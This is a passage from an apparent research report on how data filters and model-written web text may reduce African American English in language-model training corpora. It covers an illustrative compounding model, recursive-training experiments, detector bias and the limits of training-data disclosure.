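Finally, AAE speakers may move their conversations from public forums to private groups or video, or drop the spellings that classifiers recognise. Either change would lower AAE's measured share, even if the filters treated it as before and no model had written any of the text.

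### A small model of compounding

The following model is an illustration made here, not a published result. It applies to dialects with small shares, whose removal barely changes the size of a corpus:

next share = r × [(1 − m) × h + m × g × s]

Here *h* is the dialect's share of human-written text, *s* is its share of the current corpus, *m* is the fraction of newly crawled text that models wrote, and *r* is the filter's retention ratio. The ratio of the dialect's share of model-written text to its share of the corpus the models learned from is *g*. If *g* is 0.5, models trained on a corpus with 0.05% AAE write 0.025% of their text in AAE.

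Suppose *h* is 0.1% and *r* is 0.5. The first corpus contains no model-written text, so its AAE share is 0.05%. Four possible continuations follow, with *g* set to 0.5 wherever there is model-written text:

| Corpus | Fresh human text only | Models write half of the crawl | Models write 20%, 40%, 60%, then 80% | Same stock refiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0500% | 0.0500% | 0.0500% | 0.0500% |
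| Second | 0.0500% | 0.0313% | 0.0425% | 0.0250% |
| Third | 0.0500% | 0.0289% | 0.0343% | 0.0125% |
| Fourth | 0.0500% | 0.0286% | 0.0251% | 0.0063% |
| Fifth | 0.0500% | 0.0286% | 0.0150% | 0.0031% |

When models write half of the crawl, most of the fall comes at once and the share soon settles near 0.0286%. It settles because people keep supplying AAE at the same rate. In general, if *r*, *m*, *g* and *h* stay constant, the share approaches

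r × (1 − m) × h / (1 − r × m × g)

Only part of the fall from 0.0500% to 0.0286% is compounding. Model-written text contains less AAE than the text the models were trained on, so it would dilute the crawl even if the models had been trained on unfiltered human text. In that case, AAE would make up 0.0375% of every corpus after the first. The rest of the fall, from 0.0375% to 0.0286%, is compounding, which happens because the models were trained on corpora that had already lost AAE.

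The strength of this feedback is r × m × g, which is 0.125 here. If an accident removed a further 0.008 percentage points of AAE from one corpus, the next corpus would lose an extra 0.001 points and the one after that about 0.0001. An isolated loss therefore fades quickly in this example.

People could easily disagree about whether such a series counts as "compounding" just because they define the word differently. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that researchers with different definitions can look at the same results and disagree about whether a model has collapsed. Someone who expected a dialect to disappear would say that the series in the second column refutes compounding, because it levels off. Under the definition used here, the series does compound, however far the share eventually falls, because earlier losses make later corpora worse than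 they would otherwise have been.

### If models write more and more of the web

*m* may not stay constant. Hugging Face found that phrases typical of ChatGPT became much more common in crawls after early 2023. In the third scenario, where models write a growing fraction of the crawl, the AAE share falls by a little more each time. It would level off only after *m* stopped rising. If *m* stayed at 80%, the share would settle at 0.0125%.

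Much of the accelerating decline comes directly from the growth in model-written text rather than from compounding. By the fifth corpus, the dialect's share has fallen by 0.035 percentage points, and it would still have fallen by 0.020 points if every model had learned from unfiltered human text.

*A Criminology of Machines* (2025) contains a similar toy model, in which the human-written fraction of the training text declines over time. The paper's central hypothesis is that models then diverge increasingly from human language, and it calls this drift unavoidable unless synthetic text perfectly mimics human text. That model has no filter, and adding one makes the condition harder to meet, because a language model could copy its training corpus perfectly and still pass on the filter's bias. With *g* at 1 and *m* at 0.5, compounding alone makes the AAE share settle at 0.033% instead of 0.05%.

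In the extreme case, models write everything, so *m* is 1 and no new human AAE arrives. With *r* and *g* both at 0.5, each corpus then has a quarter of the previous one's AAE share. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) separates research on this synthetic-only setting from research in which human text continues to arrive. The distinction matters for dialects because, in the illustrative model, a steady supply of human text keeps the share above zero, while in a synthetic-only loop it shrinks toward zero.

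Zaghouani suggests that large projects consider limiting synthetic text to a fixed fraction, such as 20%. With *m* held at 0.2 and the other values unchanged, the AAE share would settle at about 0.042%. The filter would cause most of the remaining shortfall from 0.1%, so limiting synthetic text would not make up for the dialect the filter removes.

### What determines how much dialect models pass on

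The value of *g* depends partly on how a program chooses words from a model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives, in some context, a 20% probability to a sentence with habitual "be" and 80% to one with "usually". A program that samples from these probabilities writes the AAE version one time in five, while a program that always picks the more probable version never writes it.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, make the same point about an image-labelling program. They imagine a set of pictures of female healthcare workers, two-thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors, who can't be told apart from the pictures. A program that always picks the likelier label labels every woman a nurse, and if those labels become training data, the next program is trained on a more biased set. A program that instead samples labels according to their probability keeps the original proportions.

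Their mathematical model is probably the closest published relative of the illustration above. Each round adds some new human examples and some examples labelled by the latest model, and all the older examples stay in the dataset. If training and prediction add at most δ to whatever bias the dataset already has, then the bias of the model's predictions can never differ from that of human examples by more than

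δ × (new human examples + new model examples) / new human examples

The bias is bounded as long as some human examples keep arriving. Its limit is 2δ with equal numbers of human and model examples, and 5δ with four model examples for every human one. In Taori and Hashimoto's model, no filter removes one group's examples, and the kind of inputs to be labelled never changes. Neither simplification suits dialect, because filters remove AAE at higher rates and people can change what they ask chatbots to write.

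Some evidence suggests that untuned models reproduce the broad composition of their training text. Mansour and Heckel took two models with 1.3 billion parameters and known training mixtures, prompted each with a single random token, and generated 2,048 passages per model. A classifier then sorted the passages by likely source, such as books, Wikipedia or computer code, and the proportions roughly matched the training mixture. This suggests that *g* is near 1 for large, distinctive sources.

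It does not establish the value for a rare dialect, because at a share of 0.05%, 2,048 passages would contain about one in African American English (AAE). In addition, most model-written text on the web comes from chatbots, which tend to write in a standard variety unless asked otherwise.

*g* can also exceed 1 if enough people ask models to imitate AAE. If *g* is 3 and *r* and *m* are both 0.5, AAE's share of the corpus would settle at 0.1%, the same as its share of human-written text. An auditor who counted documents would find no underrepresentation, even though models had written three-quarters of the AAE in the corpus.

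### Compounding through the filter

A model can also influence the next corpus by helping to select its text. To make FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages for educational value, trained a classifier on most of those ratings, and used it to filter all of FineWeb, which removed 92% of the text. If a model with little exposure to AAE gave lower ratings to AAE pages, a classifier trained on its ratings would tend to remove them, and the next model would learn from even less AAE.

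In the illustrative model, this would make *r* depend on *s*. Suppose a developer halves the AAE share of one corpus, and the model trained on it then rates AAE pages so low that the next retention ratio is 0.4 instead of 0.5. The AAE share would fall from 0.05% in the first corpus to 0.04% in the next, with no model-written text in either. If each model trained on less AAE also rated AAE pages lower, the decline could continue even with fresh human text in every corpus.

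No published study appears to have tested whether a rating model's competence in AAE affects its ratings. FineWeb-Edu's very low AAE share is not evidence of such an effect, because an educational filter would probably remove casual conversation whichever model rated the text.

### Telling the explanations apart

If an audit finds that AAE's share fell from 0.050% in one corpus to 0.031% in the next, the illustrative model can explain the drop if models wrote half of the new crawl and *g* was 0.5. The figures fit equally well with no model-written text if the developer adopted a stricter filter, with a retention ratio of 0.31 instead of 0.50, or if AAE's share of human writing fell from 0.10% to 0.06%. A change in the classifier's error rate could produce them without any real decline. The two shares alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

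A third corpus would help only a little. If models still wrote half of the crawl, the next share would be 0.029%, whereas a single change of filter would leave it at 0.031%. If the classifier's specificity dropped from 0.999 to 0.9985, the resulting error would be about twenty times that difference. Even a long, accurate series of shares would not be enough, because *h*, *r* and *m* can all change between corpora. The shares in the table's third scenario, for instance, would be the same if models wrote nothing and AAE's share of human writing fell from 0.10% to 0.03%.

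Researchers therefore have to measure the parts of the process separately. The first two measurements below are of crawled pages before filtering. For the third, a researcher would run each year's filter on one unchanging set of pages:

| Explanation | AAE share of human-written pages | AAE share of model-written pages | Retention ratio on the fixed pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter filter | Steady | Steady | Falls |
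| People post less AAE | Falls | Steady at first | Steady |
| More model-written text, no feedback | Steady | Low but steady | Steady |
| Compounding through model-written text | Steady | Falls after corpora lose AAE | Steady |
| Compounding through the filter | Steady | Steady | Falls after corpora lose AAE |

The hardest step is sorting pages by whether a person or a chatbot wrote them, and Hugging Face knows of no foolproof way to do it. Crawls from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 partly avoid the problem because they contain little chatbot text. If a developer's current filter kept as much AAE from an old crawl as an earlier version did, stricter filtering could not explain a recent decline in AAE.

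Zaghouani recommends counting dialect markers in each version of a resource and using statistical models that adjust for topic and register. This would identify some false alarms, such as a decline caused by the removal of music sites, but it would not show whether an earlier loss had caused a later one. Even the patterns in the last two rows could be coincidences, because developers change post-training and filters for many reasons.

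A comparison of two models partly tests the first link in the chain. Penedo and colleagues trained two models of the same size on equal amounts of text, one from FineWeb and the other from FineWeb-Edu, and the FineWeb model predicted a set of AAE tweets better. It also predicted Reddit and 4chan posts better, so its advantage may have come from informal writing in general rather than from AAE.

To test this directly, a researcher would train two models on corpora that differed only in their amount of AAE, have both respond to the same prompts, mix each model's text with the same human-written pages, and run the same filter on both mixtures. With the values used above, if the original corpora had AAE shares of 0.10% and 0.05%, the filtered mixtures would have shares of 0.0375% and 0.0313%. The difference of about 0.006 percentage points would be the part of the original loss that had carried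 over.

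## What recursive training experiments show about dialect

Many predictions that language models will erode dialects draw on experiments with recursive training, in which a model learns from text that an earlier model wrote. Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Dialect forms are rare in training corpora.
2. Models trained on model-written text lose rare forms.
3. Real corpora contain enough model-written text for this to matter.
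4. Dialects will therefore fade from corpora and models.

Zaghouani applies this reasoning to dialect resources in a conceptual paper. A dialect's distinctive words and constructions are often uncommon in any one corpus, so Zaghouani infers that recursive training would remove them first. In *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to small languages and marginalised communities.

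Dialect forms are rare in corpora as a whole but can be common in context. Suppose 0.1% of a corpus is in AAE, and habitual "be" appears once in every 500 words of AAE. It then appears only once in every 500,000 words of the corpus. But if a user writes to a chatbot in AAE and it answers in AAE, the relevant frequency is one in 500. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge a similar point about languages, since users usually tell a multilingual model which language to write in. The rate at which models drop a dialect therefore depends partly on what people ask them to write.

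### How recursive training loses rare forms

Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They used the term "model collapse" for the progressive decline of models trained on text generated by their predecessors. Later researchers cite them for the finding that the least probable events disappear first.

Chance alone can cause such losses. If a form has probability *p* at each word, the probability that it is missing from a sample of *n* words is

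(1 − p)^n

A form that occurs once in a million words has about a 37% chance of being absent from a million-word sample. If it is absent, a program that copied the frequencies in the sample could never produce it. Neural language models still could, because they give some probability to sequences that are not in their training data.

A rare form can also become more common by chance. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, describe recursive training as a random walk in which each sample's size determines the step size. They prove that, under mild conditions, the samples must keep growing from round to round to prevent collapse.

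The way a program chooses words also causes a systematic loss of dialect forms. Many programs discard the least probable tokens before choosing one, which can exclude a dialect form no matter how large the sample is.

Early studies established that variety shrinks. In the extreme case, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls "total collapse", a model ends up producing a single token. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) examined language itself rather than performance and, according to *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, found that vocabulary, syntax and meaning all became less varied. However, a general decline in variety does not show which forms disappear first.

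### Seventeen features over eleven generations

Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, followed individual features of English through recursive training. Liu used five open models with between 124 million and 2.8 billion parameters: GPT-2, three sizes of Pythia and one of OPT. In each round, each model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and then trained on them, with no human-written text added. This gave eleven generations, counting the original model.

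Before measuring any changes, Liu chose 17 features and gave each a structural depth, meaning the number of nested grammatical relations that a sentence needs in order to contain it. Words such as *however* have a depth of 0 because a writer can drop them into almost any sentence. The subjunctive, as in *if she were here*, has a depth of 3. These are some of the changes in GPT-2 between the first and last generations:

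| Depth | Feature | Change in frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Discourse markers (*however*, *moreover*) | +126% |
| 0 | Hedges (*perhaps*, *maybe*) | +44% |
| 0 | Exclamation marks | −99% |
| 1 | Regular past tense | +80% |
| 1 | Semicolons | −64% |
| 2 | Question marks | −92% |
| 2 | Passive voice | −56% |
| 2 | Irregular past tense | −52% |
| 2 | Adverbial clauses | +2% |
| 3 | Subjunctive | −53% |

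On average, features of depth 0 grew by 25%, while those of depths 1, 2 and 3 fell by 10%, 47% and 53%. When Liu trained GPT-2 on fresh human text for the same number of rounds, the features hardly changed, and depth did not predict the small changes that occurred. This is good evidence that training on the model's own text caused the shift.

Across all five models, the structural depth of a dialect feature had a rank correlation of 0.54 with its rate of decline, compared with 0.23 for its frequency. Liu concludes that recursive training removes structurally deep features before rare ones, whereas the usual explanation of model collapse implies that rare features should decline fastest.

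The evidence for that ordering is weaker than it sounds. In GPT-2 alone, the correlation between depth and decline was 0.37 and not statistically significant (p = 0.14). A direct test of whether depth predicts decline better than frequency narrowly missed significance at the 0.05 level (p = 0.059). The direction of the frequency effect is also unclear. Liu states that its sign in GPT-2 contradicts the rarity explanation, but among the 11 features whose starting frequencies the paper reports, the rarer ones declined slightly more.

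The other models also complicate the claim that deep syntax disappears. In the largest, Pythia-2.8B, features of depth 2 fell by an average of only 3%, and the subjunctive became 4% more common. Depth still predicted the ranking because surface features increased by an average of 345%. In Pythia-1.4B, question marks increased by 44%. Liu's prompts were all openings of statements, which discourage questions, so the 92% fall in GPT-2 is best treated as an upper limit.

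### What the results imply for dialect features

None of the 17 features is specific to a dialect. It is also unclear where a dropped copula would fall on Liu's scale of depth, because it is the absence of a word. Spellings such as *talmbout* are easier to place because they are surface forms. Multiple negation, as in *I ain't doing nothing wrong*, links several parts of a clause and would probably count as deeper.

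If models lose the deeper features of a dialect more readily than its surface features, a model could keep AAE spellings while losing AAE grammar. Its writing would come to resemble the imitation AAE that annotators found in C4. CGEdit would be more likely to detect this change than Blodgett and colleagues' classifier, which does not analyze grammar.

But surface forms can also decline. Exclamation marks, which have a depth of 0, almost vanished from GPT-2's text. Liu argues that they were too rare to benefit from the process that multiplied other surface features. This is unconvincing, because hedges started at nearly the same rate (1.16 per thousand tokens, against 1.03) and became more common.

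GPT-2's text also drifted towards formal essays, which use *however* often and exclamation marks rarely, and this change of genre may explain more. Liu accepts that the drift may have affected the size of the changes but argues that it cannot account for the pattern by depth. For dialect, the drift could matter more than depth. Much of the AAE on the web is in informal writing, so a model whose writing became more formal would probably use less AAE, whatever the structure of the dialect's grammar.

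Liu's test of rarity also does not cover forms as rare as most dialect features. The subjunctive, the rarest feature with a reported frequency, occurred about 0.24 times per thousand tokens. At that rate, the 768,000 tokens a model wrote each round would contain about 180 subjunctives, far too many to disappear by chance. Habitual "be", at the rate of one in 500,000 words assumed above, would appear about once. Rarity could therefore determine whether dialect forms survive, even if it matters little for the features Liu tested.

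### Why falling perplexity hid the loss

GPT-2's perplexity on its own text fell from 41.2 to 13.1 over the experiment. The model would seem to have improved greatly if perplexity were the only measure.

But the text changed along with the model. As GPT-2's writing became more uniform, it became easier to predict, and it no longer contained the questions and passives that would have raised the score.

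Common measures of complexity were misleading too, because they are averages and do not show which constructions remain. The average depth of GPT-2's sentence structures rose by 45%, and the variety of words within each 100-word stretch rose by 10%. Liu attributes the deeper structures to long chains of loosely joined phrases.

A fixed set of human-written dialect texts avoids the problem, because a model that had lost habitual "be" would have a higher loss wherever the form appears in those texts. Researchers would also need to count dialect features in the models' output.

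### An experiment in which rarity mattered

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found that rarity had a much stronger effect. They ran ten rounds with two larger models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. In each round, they had the latest model write 50,000 passages, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on them.

The researchers tracked 50 English constructions and divided them into four groups by frequency. They measured each group's entropy, which is high when a text uses many constructions in similar proportions and low when a few dominate. In Llama 2, the rarest group kept 32% of its original entropy after ten rounds, while the most common group kept 88%. The correlation between a construction's frequency (on a logarithmic scale) and how long it survived was 0.73.

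The function of a construction also seemed to matter. Constructions that depend on the surrounding conversation, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 rounds on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence patterns. Left-dislocation, which is common in casual speech (*My brother, he works nights*), disappeared early. Since many of these constructions are also rare, the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of rarity from that of function.

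Guo and colleagues' findings conflict with Liu's emphasis on depth. Liu tracked the frequency of 17 features, several of them punctuation marks, in smaller models, while Guo and colleagues measured variety within groups of constructions. Guo and colleagues also trained a fresh copy of the model in each round, whereas Liu kept training the same one. Either the features or the method could explain the conflict.

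Both studies found that irregular verbs declined. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, irregular forms in English fell by 43%, and by the third round uncommon ones such as *wrung* were being replaced by regular forms such as *wringed*. The very common *went* largely survived. A tendency towards regular forms would not always favour the standard variety. AAE speakers can say *he come* as well as *they come*, a more regular pattern than the standard one. But a model that rarely writes AAE might never produce enough of these verbs for the tendency to have an effect.

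When the researchers kept only the 70% of passages that another model rated best for answering questions, consistency and summarisation, irregular verbs fell by 15% instead of 43%. The same filtering could worsen the decline of a dialect if the rating model gave dialect passages lower scores.

Neither study tested a dialect, and a limited search found no recursive training experiment that directly measured AAE or any other dialect. Experiments therefore support the second step of the argument for rare constructions in general, but applying it to dialect is still an inference.

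### The same model or a fresh start?

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* studies gender and professions using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. It has two training regimes, one that keeps the same model throughout and one that restarts each round. A dialect experiment would have to choose between them.

To measure bias, the researchers gave the model a person's biography and asked it to choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. They compared its accuracy for men and women in each of 28 professions and combined the differences into one gap. After training on human-written biographies, the gap was 13.2 percentage points. The model then wrote new biographies in one of two ways, either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real one or by imitating three examples. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which was 42.1% before the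 first round:

| Regime | Source of new biographies | Gap after round 1 | Gap after round 5 | MMLU after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model throughout | Continued openings | 15.8 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Same model throughout | Imitated examples | 16.4 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Restart each round | Continued openings | 17.5 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Restart each round | Imitated examples | 16.4 | 18.9 | 37.3% |

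The paper concludes that bias grows more when the same model keeps training. The table supports this for continued openings but not for imitated examples, where the gap ended lower in the model that kept training. That model's general ability had fallen to about the level of guessing, and its accuracy at identifying professions had dropped from 80% to 72%. A gap can shrink because a model has become worse for everyone, so an auditor who tracked only the difference between AAE and Standard American English could mistake the decline for progress.

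In the restarted model that continued real openings, nearly all of the increase in the gap came in the first round, and the gap then fluctuated between 14.2 and 18.3. That looks more like a single loss than one that compounds from round to round. With imitated examples, the restarted model's gap rose more gradually, which is closer to what compounding would produce.

Small differences in the table are unreliable. According to the paper's main description, both regimes start from the same model, so their first-round results should match, but they differ by 1.7 points for continued openings.

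Perplexity was again a poor indicator of bias. In the model that kept training on continued openings, it improved from 16.1 to 10.6 while bias increased. The researchers calculated perplexity on each round's own training text, so the improvement may have the same explanation as in Liu's experiment.

Training each model from scratch is a cleaner test than continuing from an existing model of whether dialect losses pass from one corpus to the next. Commercial developers may use a mix of the two, since a new model can start either way.

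### Replacing human text or adding to it

In all of these experiments, each round's model-written text replaced the text from the round before. Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected to this design in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). In their experiments, the human text stayed in the training set and model-written text accumulated alongside it. Later papers, including Liu's, cite the study as finding that this limits or prevents collapse.

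Replacement leaves none of the original text in the corpus after the first round. Accumulation keeps all of it, so the number of AAE documents never falls, even if their share of the corpus does. If each round adds as much text as the original corpus contained, the human text still makes up one-eleventh of the corpus after ten rounds.

There is a strong objection to any forecast that takes its rate of loss from a replacement experiment, because people go on writing and developers can keep old crawls. Liu expects the pattern by depth to persist when human text is mixed in, but did not test this.

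Jarvis and colleagues reply that accumulation protects some communities less than others. The most reassuring forecasts assume plentiful human text, which many communities lack. Generated text is also cheap to produce, so it could exceed human text sooner in a small language than in English. If a community writes 1,000 pages a year and chatbots add another 1,000, half of its new text is model-written, even if the share for the whole web is much lower.

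They also cite work suggesting that, at a large enough scale, even 1% synthetic text can reduce the benefit of adding more data. This concerns how fast models improve as their training sets grow. It doesn't establish that a dialect's share or a model's competence in that dialect would decline.

Jarvis and colleagues report one preliminary result of their own. They used GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of sentences in several languages and then added sentences that the model had generated. The perplexity distributions shifted most for lower-resource languages. But they describe no retraining between rounds, and GPT-2 was trained mainly on English. The result shows that generated sentences differ from human ones, and more so in some languages, but not that a model forgets those languages.

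*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* provides some indirect evidence on mixtures of human and model text. In the runs where a model continued real biography openings, people had written nearly half of the training text, yet the gap still widened. This suggests that a large share of human text does not always prevent bias from growing. These runs did not test accumulation, however, because people wrote only the openings and a model finished every biography.

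Keeping older human text in the training corpus helps preserve the dialect forms it contains, but only if later filters do not remove them. It also cannot replace collecting new dialect writing, because older text lacks the constructions and slang that speakers have adopted since.

### How much of the web models write

The best recent estimate of AI text on the web covers crawled pages rather than finished corpora. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl releases between January 2019 and August 2026 for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They estimate that 24% of eligible pages in the latest release contained text that a language model had generated or edited. That share grew by about 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

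Other published figures are hard to compare with this one. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that generated content made up roughly 30% of the internet in 2025. Visokay and colleagues' growth rate implies a much lower share of crawlable pages, rising from about 11% to 19% that year. They also mention an audit that detected AI use in about 9% of articles from American newspapers in summer 2025. The AI-generated share of newly published articles can be higher than the share of all pages, because a crawl includes many pages that people wrote years ago.

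A quarter of pages is not necessarily a quarter of the text, because Visokay and colleagues counted pages that people had written and a model had revised, and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. If a model corrected the grammar of an AAE post, the page could count as AI-edited even though most of the words were the speaker's own, but the corrections could still remove dialect.

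The increase was greatest on sites with few important links to them. In August 2026, 27.5% of pages in the least connected group contained generated or edited text, compared with 11.6% in the most connected group. The least connected group includes the sites of small businesses and local organisations, as well as personal pages. Most of the C4 pages that Deas and colleagues' classifier flagged as AAE also came from obscure sites. Model-written text may therefore be spreading fastest in the part of the web where crawlers find much of their dialect text, although nobody appears to have measured the two together.

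A limited search found no comparable estimate for a filtered pretraining corpus. Filters could lower the fraction of model-written text by removing spam or raise it by favouring polished prose. The 24% figure therefore supports the claim that such text is common enough to matter, but does not measure how much of it a model learns from.

It also doesn't imply that dialects will disappear. In the previous section's illustrative calculation, AAE made up 0.050% of a corpus with no model-written text. If models wrote 24% of the crawl and everything else stayed the same, that share would settle at about 0.040%. This would be a real loss, but a much smaller one than in an experiment with no human text.

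### What detectors miss

These estimates depend on detectors that make errors. Visokay and colleagues used Open Pangram, a language model trained to recognise generated text, and Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two models. Binoculars detected only 15% of the generated text in a multilingual test, so the researchers used it only for English.

They corrected for errors with labelled examples and with crawls from before 2022. Those early pages contain very little chatbot text, so almost everything a detector flags in them is a false positive. Even after the correction, the estimates for 2019 ranged from 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how well connected the sites were, so the later figures may include a few percentage points of error.

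The researchers allowed error rates to vary with language, type of site and length of text, but not with dialect. Leaving out dialect barely affects an estimate for the whole web, because dialect pages are rare, but it matters a great deal when estimating how much of the AAE in a crawl came from people.

Detectors of machine-written text could err in either direction on dialect. Many treat predictability as a sign of machine writing. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reviews studies in which detectors wrongly flagged non-native English writers more often than native ones, and links this to the non-native writers' simpler sentences and smaller vocabulary. AAE tends to be less predictable to language models than standard text, so a detector might flag it less often and miss machine-written imitations of it.

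Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, tested four open detectors on AAE, Singaporean English and Standard American English. The AAE texts were tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' collection. All four detectors had lower recall on AAE than on Standard American English:

| Detector | Recall, AAE | Recall, Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| E5-small | 0.71 | 0.97 |
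| Radar | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| ZipPy | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Basu and colleagues state that they evaluated the detectors only on human-written texts and that low recall means more false accusations. On that reading, Desklib wrongly labelled 80% of the AAE texts and 65% of the standard ones as AI-generated.

The figures call for caution because the paper does not define its measures clearly. Precision would be uninformative if calculated on human-written texts alone, yet the reported precision scores vary widely. Radar's precision of 0.30 and recall of 0.52 on AAE cannot both be right if the test had equal numbers of human and generated texts, as the dataset description implies. ZipPy's high recall does not show that it is accurate, since its precision of 0.50 suggests that it gave nearly every text the same label. The AAE and standard texts also came from different collections, so they may differ in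 more than dialect.

If a developer tried to prevent model collapse by removing every page that a detector flagged as generated, false positives on AAE would make the detector another filter that removes dialect. If the detector missed generated AAE, an auditor would count imitations as evidence that speakers' own writing was holding steady.

Researchers could use old crawls to measure the false positives. The pages in C4 date from April 2019, and AAE speakers have already confirmed AAE features in several hundred of them. Researchers could remove the texts that these annotators judged to have no human author, run current detectors on the rest, and compare the results with those for standard English pages of similar length from the same crawl.

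## Why long-run evidence is scarce and what would supply it

Researchers have made most of the measurements described so far only once. To repeat one, they need access to the original test texts, to later corpora and models, and to the earlier models for comparison. Developers, platforms and data owners often refuse or withdraw this access.

### What researchers cannot get

Undisclosed training data is the largest obstacle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Five of the questions concerned the properties of the training data: its size, languages and subject areas, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether an outsider could rebuild it. Companies satisfied an average of 15% of these, the lowest result for any topic, and eight of them, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic,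 satisfied none. Only IBM satisfied all five. None of the 100 questions is about dialect, so a company could get the point for languages by disclosing how much of its text is in English, without revealing how much of that English is African American English.

The index's own scores are hard to compare across years. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 questions unchanged, made several others stricter, and compiled the reports for six companies that had not submitted any. Some of the decline is real, since AI21 Labs published the computing power used for its model in 2024 and withheld it in 2025, but we can't tell how much from the two averages.

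A developer that describes its corpus may still leave out details an auditor needs. Meta disclosed that the text for its first LLaMA model included five Common Crawl releases from 2017 to 2020, but not which five, or the details of the classifier that filtered them. The developers of an open imitation, described in *RedPajama* (2024), had to choose their own releases, which dated from 2019 to 2023. AAE's share of RedPajama is therefore poor evidence of its share of Meta's corpus. Releasing a model's parameters doesn't solve the problem either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 prominent open releases and found none with the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

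European law now requires some disclosure. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union must publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the contents. Successive summaries could in principle form a time series, because a developer that keeps training a model on new data must update its summary, normally every six months. For dialect, however, the required details are too coarse:

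- Developers report the amount of text in one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They do not have to give the exact mix of sources.
- They must describe the languages covered, but regional or demographic characteristics of the whole training set only where that information is readily available and practicable to report.
- The figures describe the data after processing, so they cannot show what the filters removed. The section on processing covers copyright and illegal content and excludes the selection of data to make a model more capable, which is the purpose of most quality filters.
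- Large developers that run their own crawlers must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Most of the C4 pages that the AAE classifier flagged came from obscure sites, which could easily fall outside such a list. A developer that relied on Common Crawl alone would not need to list any domains, because the template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset.

*EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that it is also unclear whether the 10% applies to each type of content or to the total, so two developers could compile their lists differently. The template does have optional boxes where a developer could report dialect retention ratios.

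Compliance has also been slow. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, assessed five published summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. The Commission's AI Office sent formal requests in late August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began, to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

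Long-run comparisons are also harder because companies retire models. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-002, the most accurate question-answering model in HELM, in January 2024, so nobody outside the company can now run it on a new dialect test. Wan and colleagues report that six companies disclose no protocol for versioning and retiring their models. The lack of disclosure matters more for companies such as Amazon that offer access only through their own servers than for Meta and DeepSeek, whose released models anyone can store.

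Even an available model may not return the probabilities needed to measure how well it predicts dialect text. HELM could measure how well OpenAI's models predicted tweets because the company's interface at the time returned the probability of every token in text the user supplied. The later chat interface returned probabilities only for tokens the model had written, so it could not be used to measure loss on a tweet. As a result, Yang's 2026 study includes GPT-5.5's accuracy on AAE problems but reports perplexity gaps only for models with downloadable parameters.

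Blodgett and colleagues built their classifier from public tweets with coordinates, and most of the later test sets also come from Twitter. In 2023 Twitter, now called X, ended free access for academic researchers. A team that wanted to retrain the classifier on current language would have to pay for tweets or find another source.

Other collections exist but cannot be freely shared. Korea's AI Hub, which supplied the recordings for KoDialectBench, confirmed its rules to Han in writing. Researchers may release a model trained on the recordings, but not the data or anything extracted from it. This restriction covers even Han's list of regional markers, because Han compiled it from the corpus's labels. The agency also treats storage on an overseas platform as export.

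The 1,000 test sentences may not be posted online, so Han published the scoring code and hashes of the sentences, which are short codes that identify a piece of data without revealing it. Anyone with a licensed copy of the corpus can use the hashes to find the same sentences and check that the text is unchanged. A researcher without a licence cannot repeat the test, and nobody could if AI Hub stopped supplying that version. However, the restriction also makes the sentences less likely to enter a training corpus, which helps long-run measurement.

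### The nearest things to a time series

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI, concludes that the standardised data needed to track fairness over time does not exist. For dialect, there are a few incomplete data series.

The best candidate for long-run evidence is the Allen Institute's line of corpora: Dolma, then Olmo-mix, then Dolma 3. The institute has also released the models it trained on them, so researchers could measure both dialect share in the corpora and dialect competence in the models. The printed percentages and the counts from Deas and colleagues imply opposite changes in AAE's share between Dolma and Olmo-mix. Their audit did not include Dolma 3. The mix of sources also changed, with Common Crawl pages rising from 78% of documents in Dolma to 96% in Olmo-mix. Running one classifier over all three corpora and having AAE speakers check a sample from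 each could settle how the share changed, but separating the effect of the filters from the effect of the sources would take more work.

A single corpus can also provide a time series if each document has a date. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) lists which corpora include dates. C4 has web addresses and collection dates, but OpenWebText and The Pile have neither, so an auditor can't sort their documents by year.

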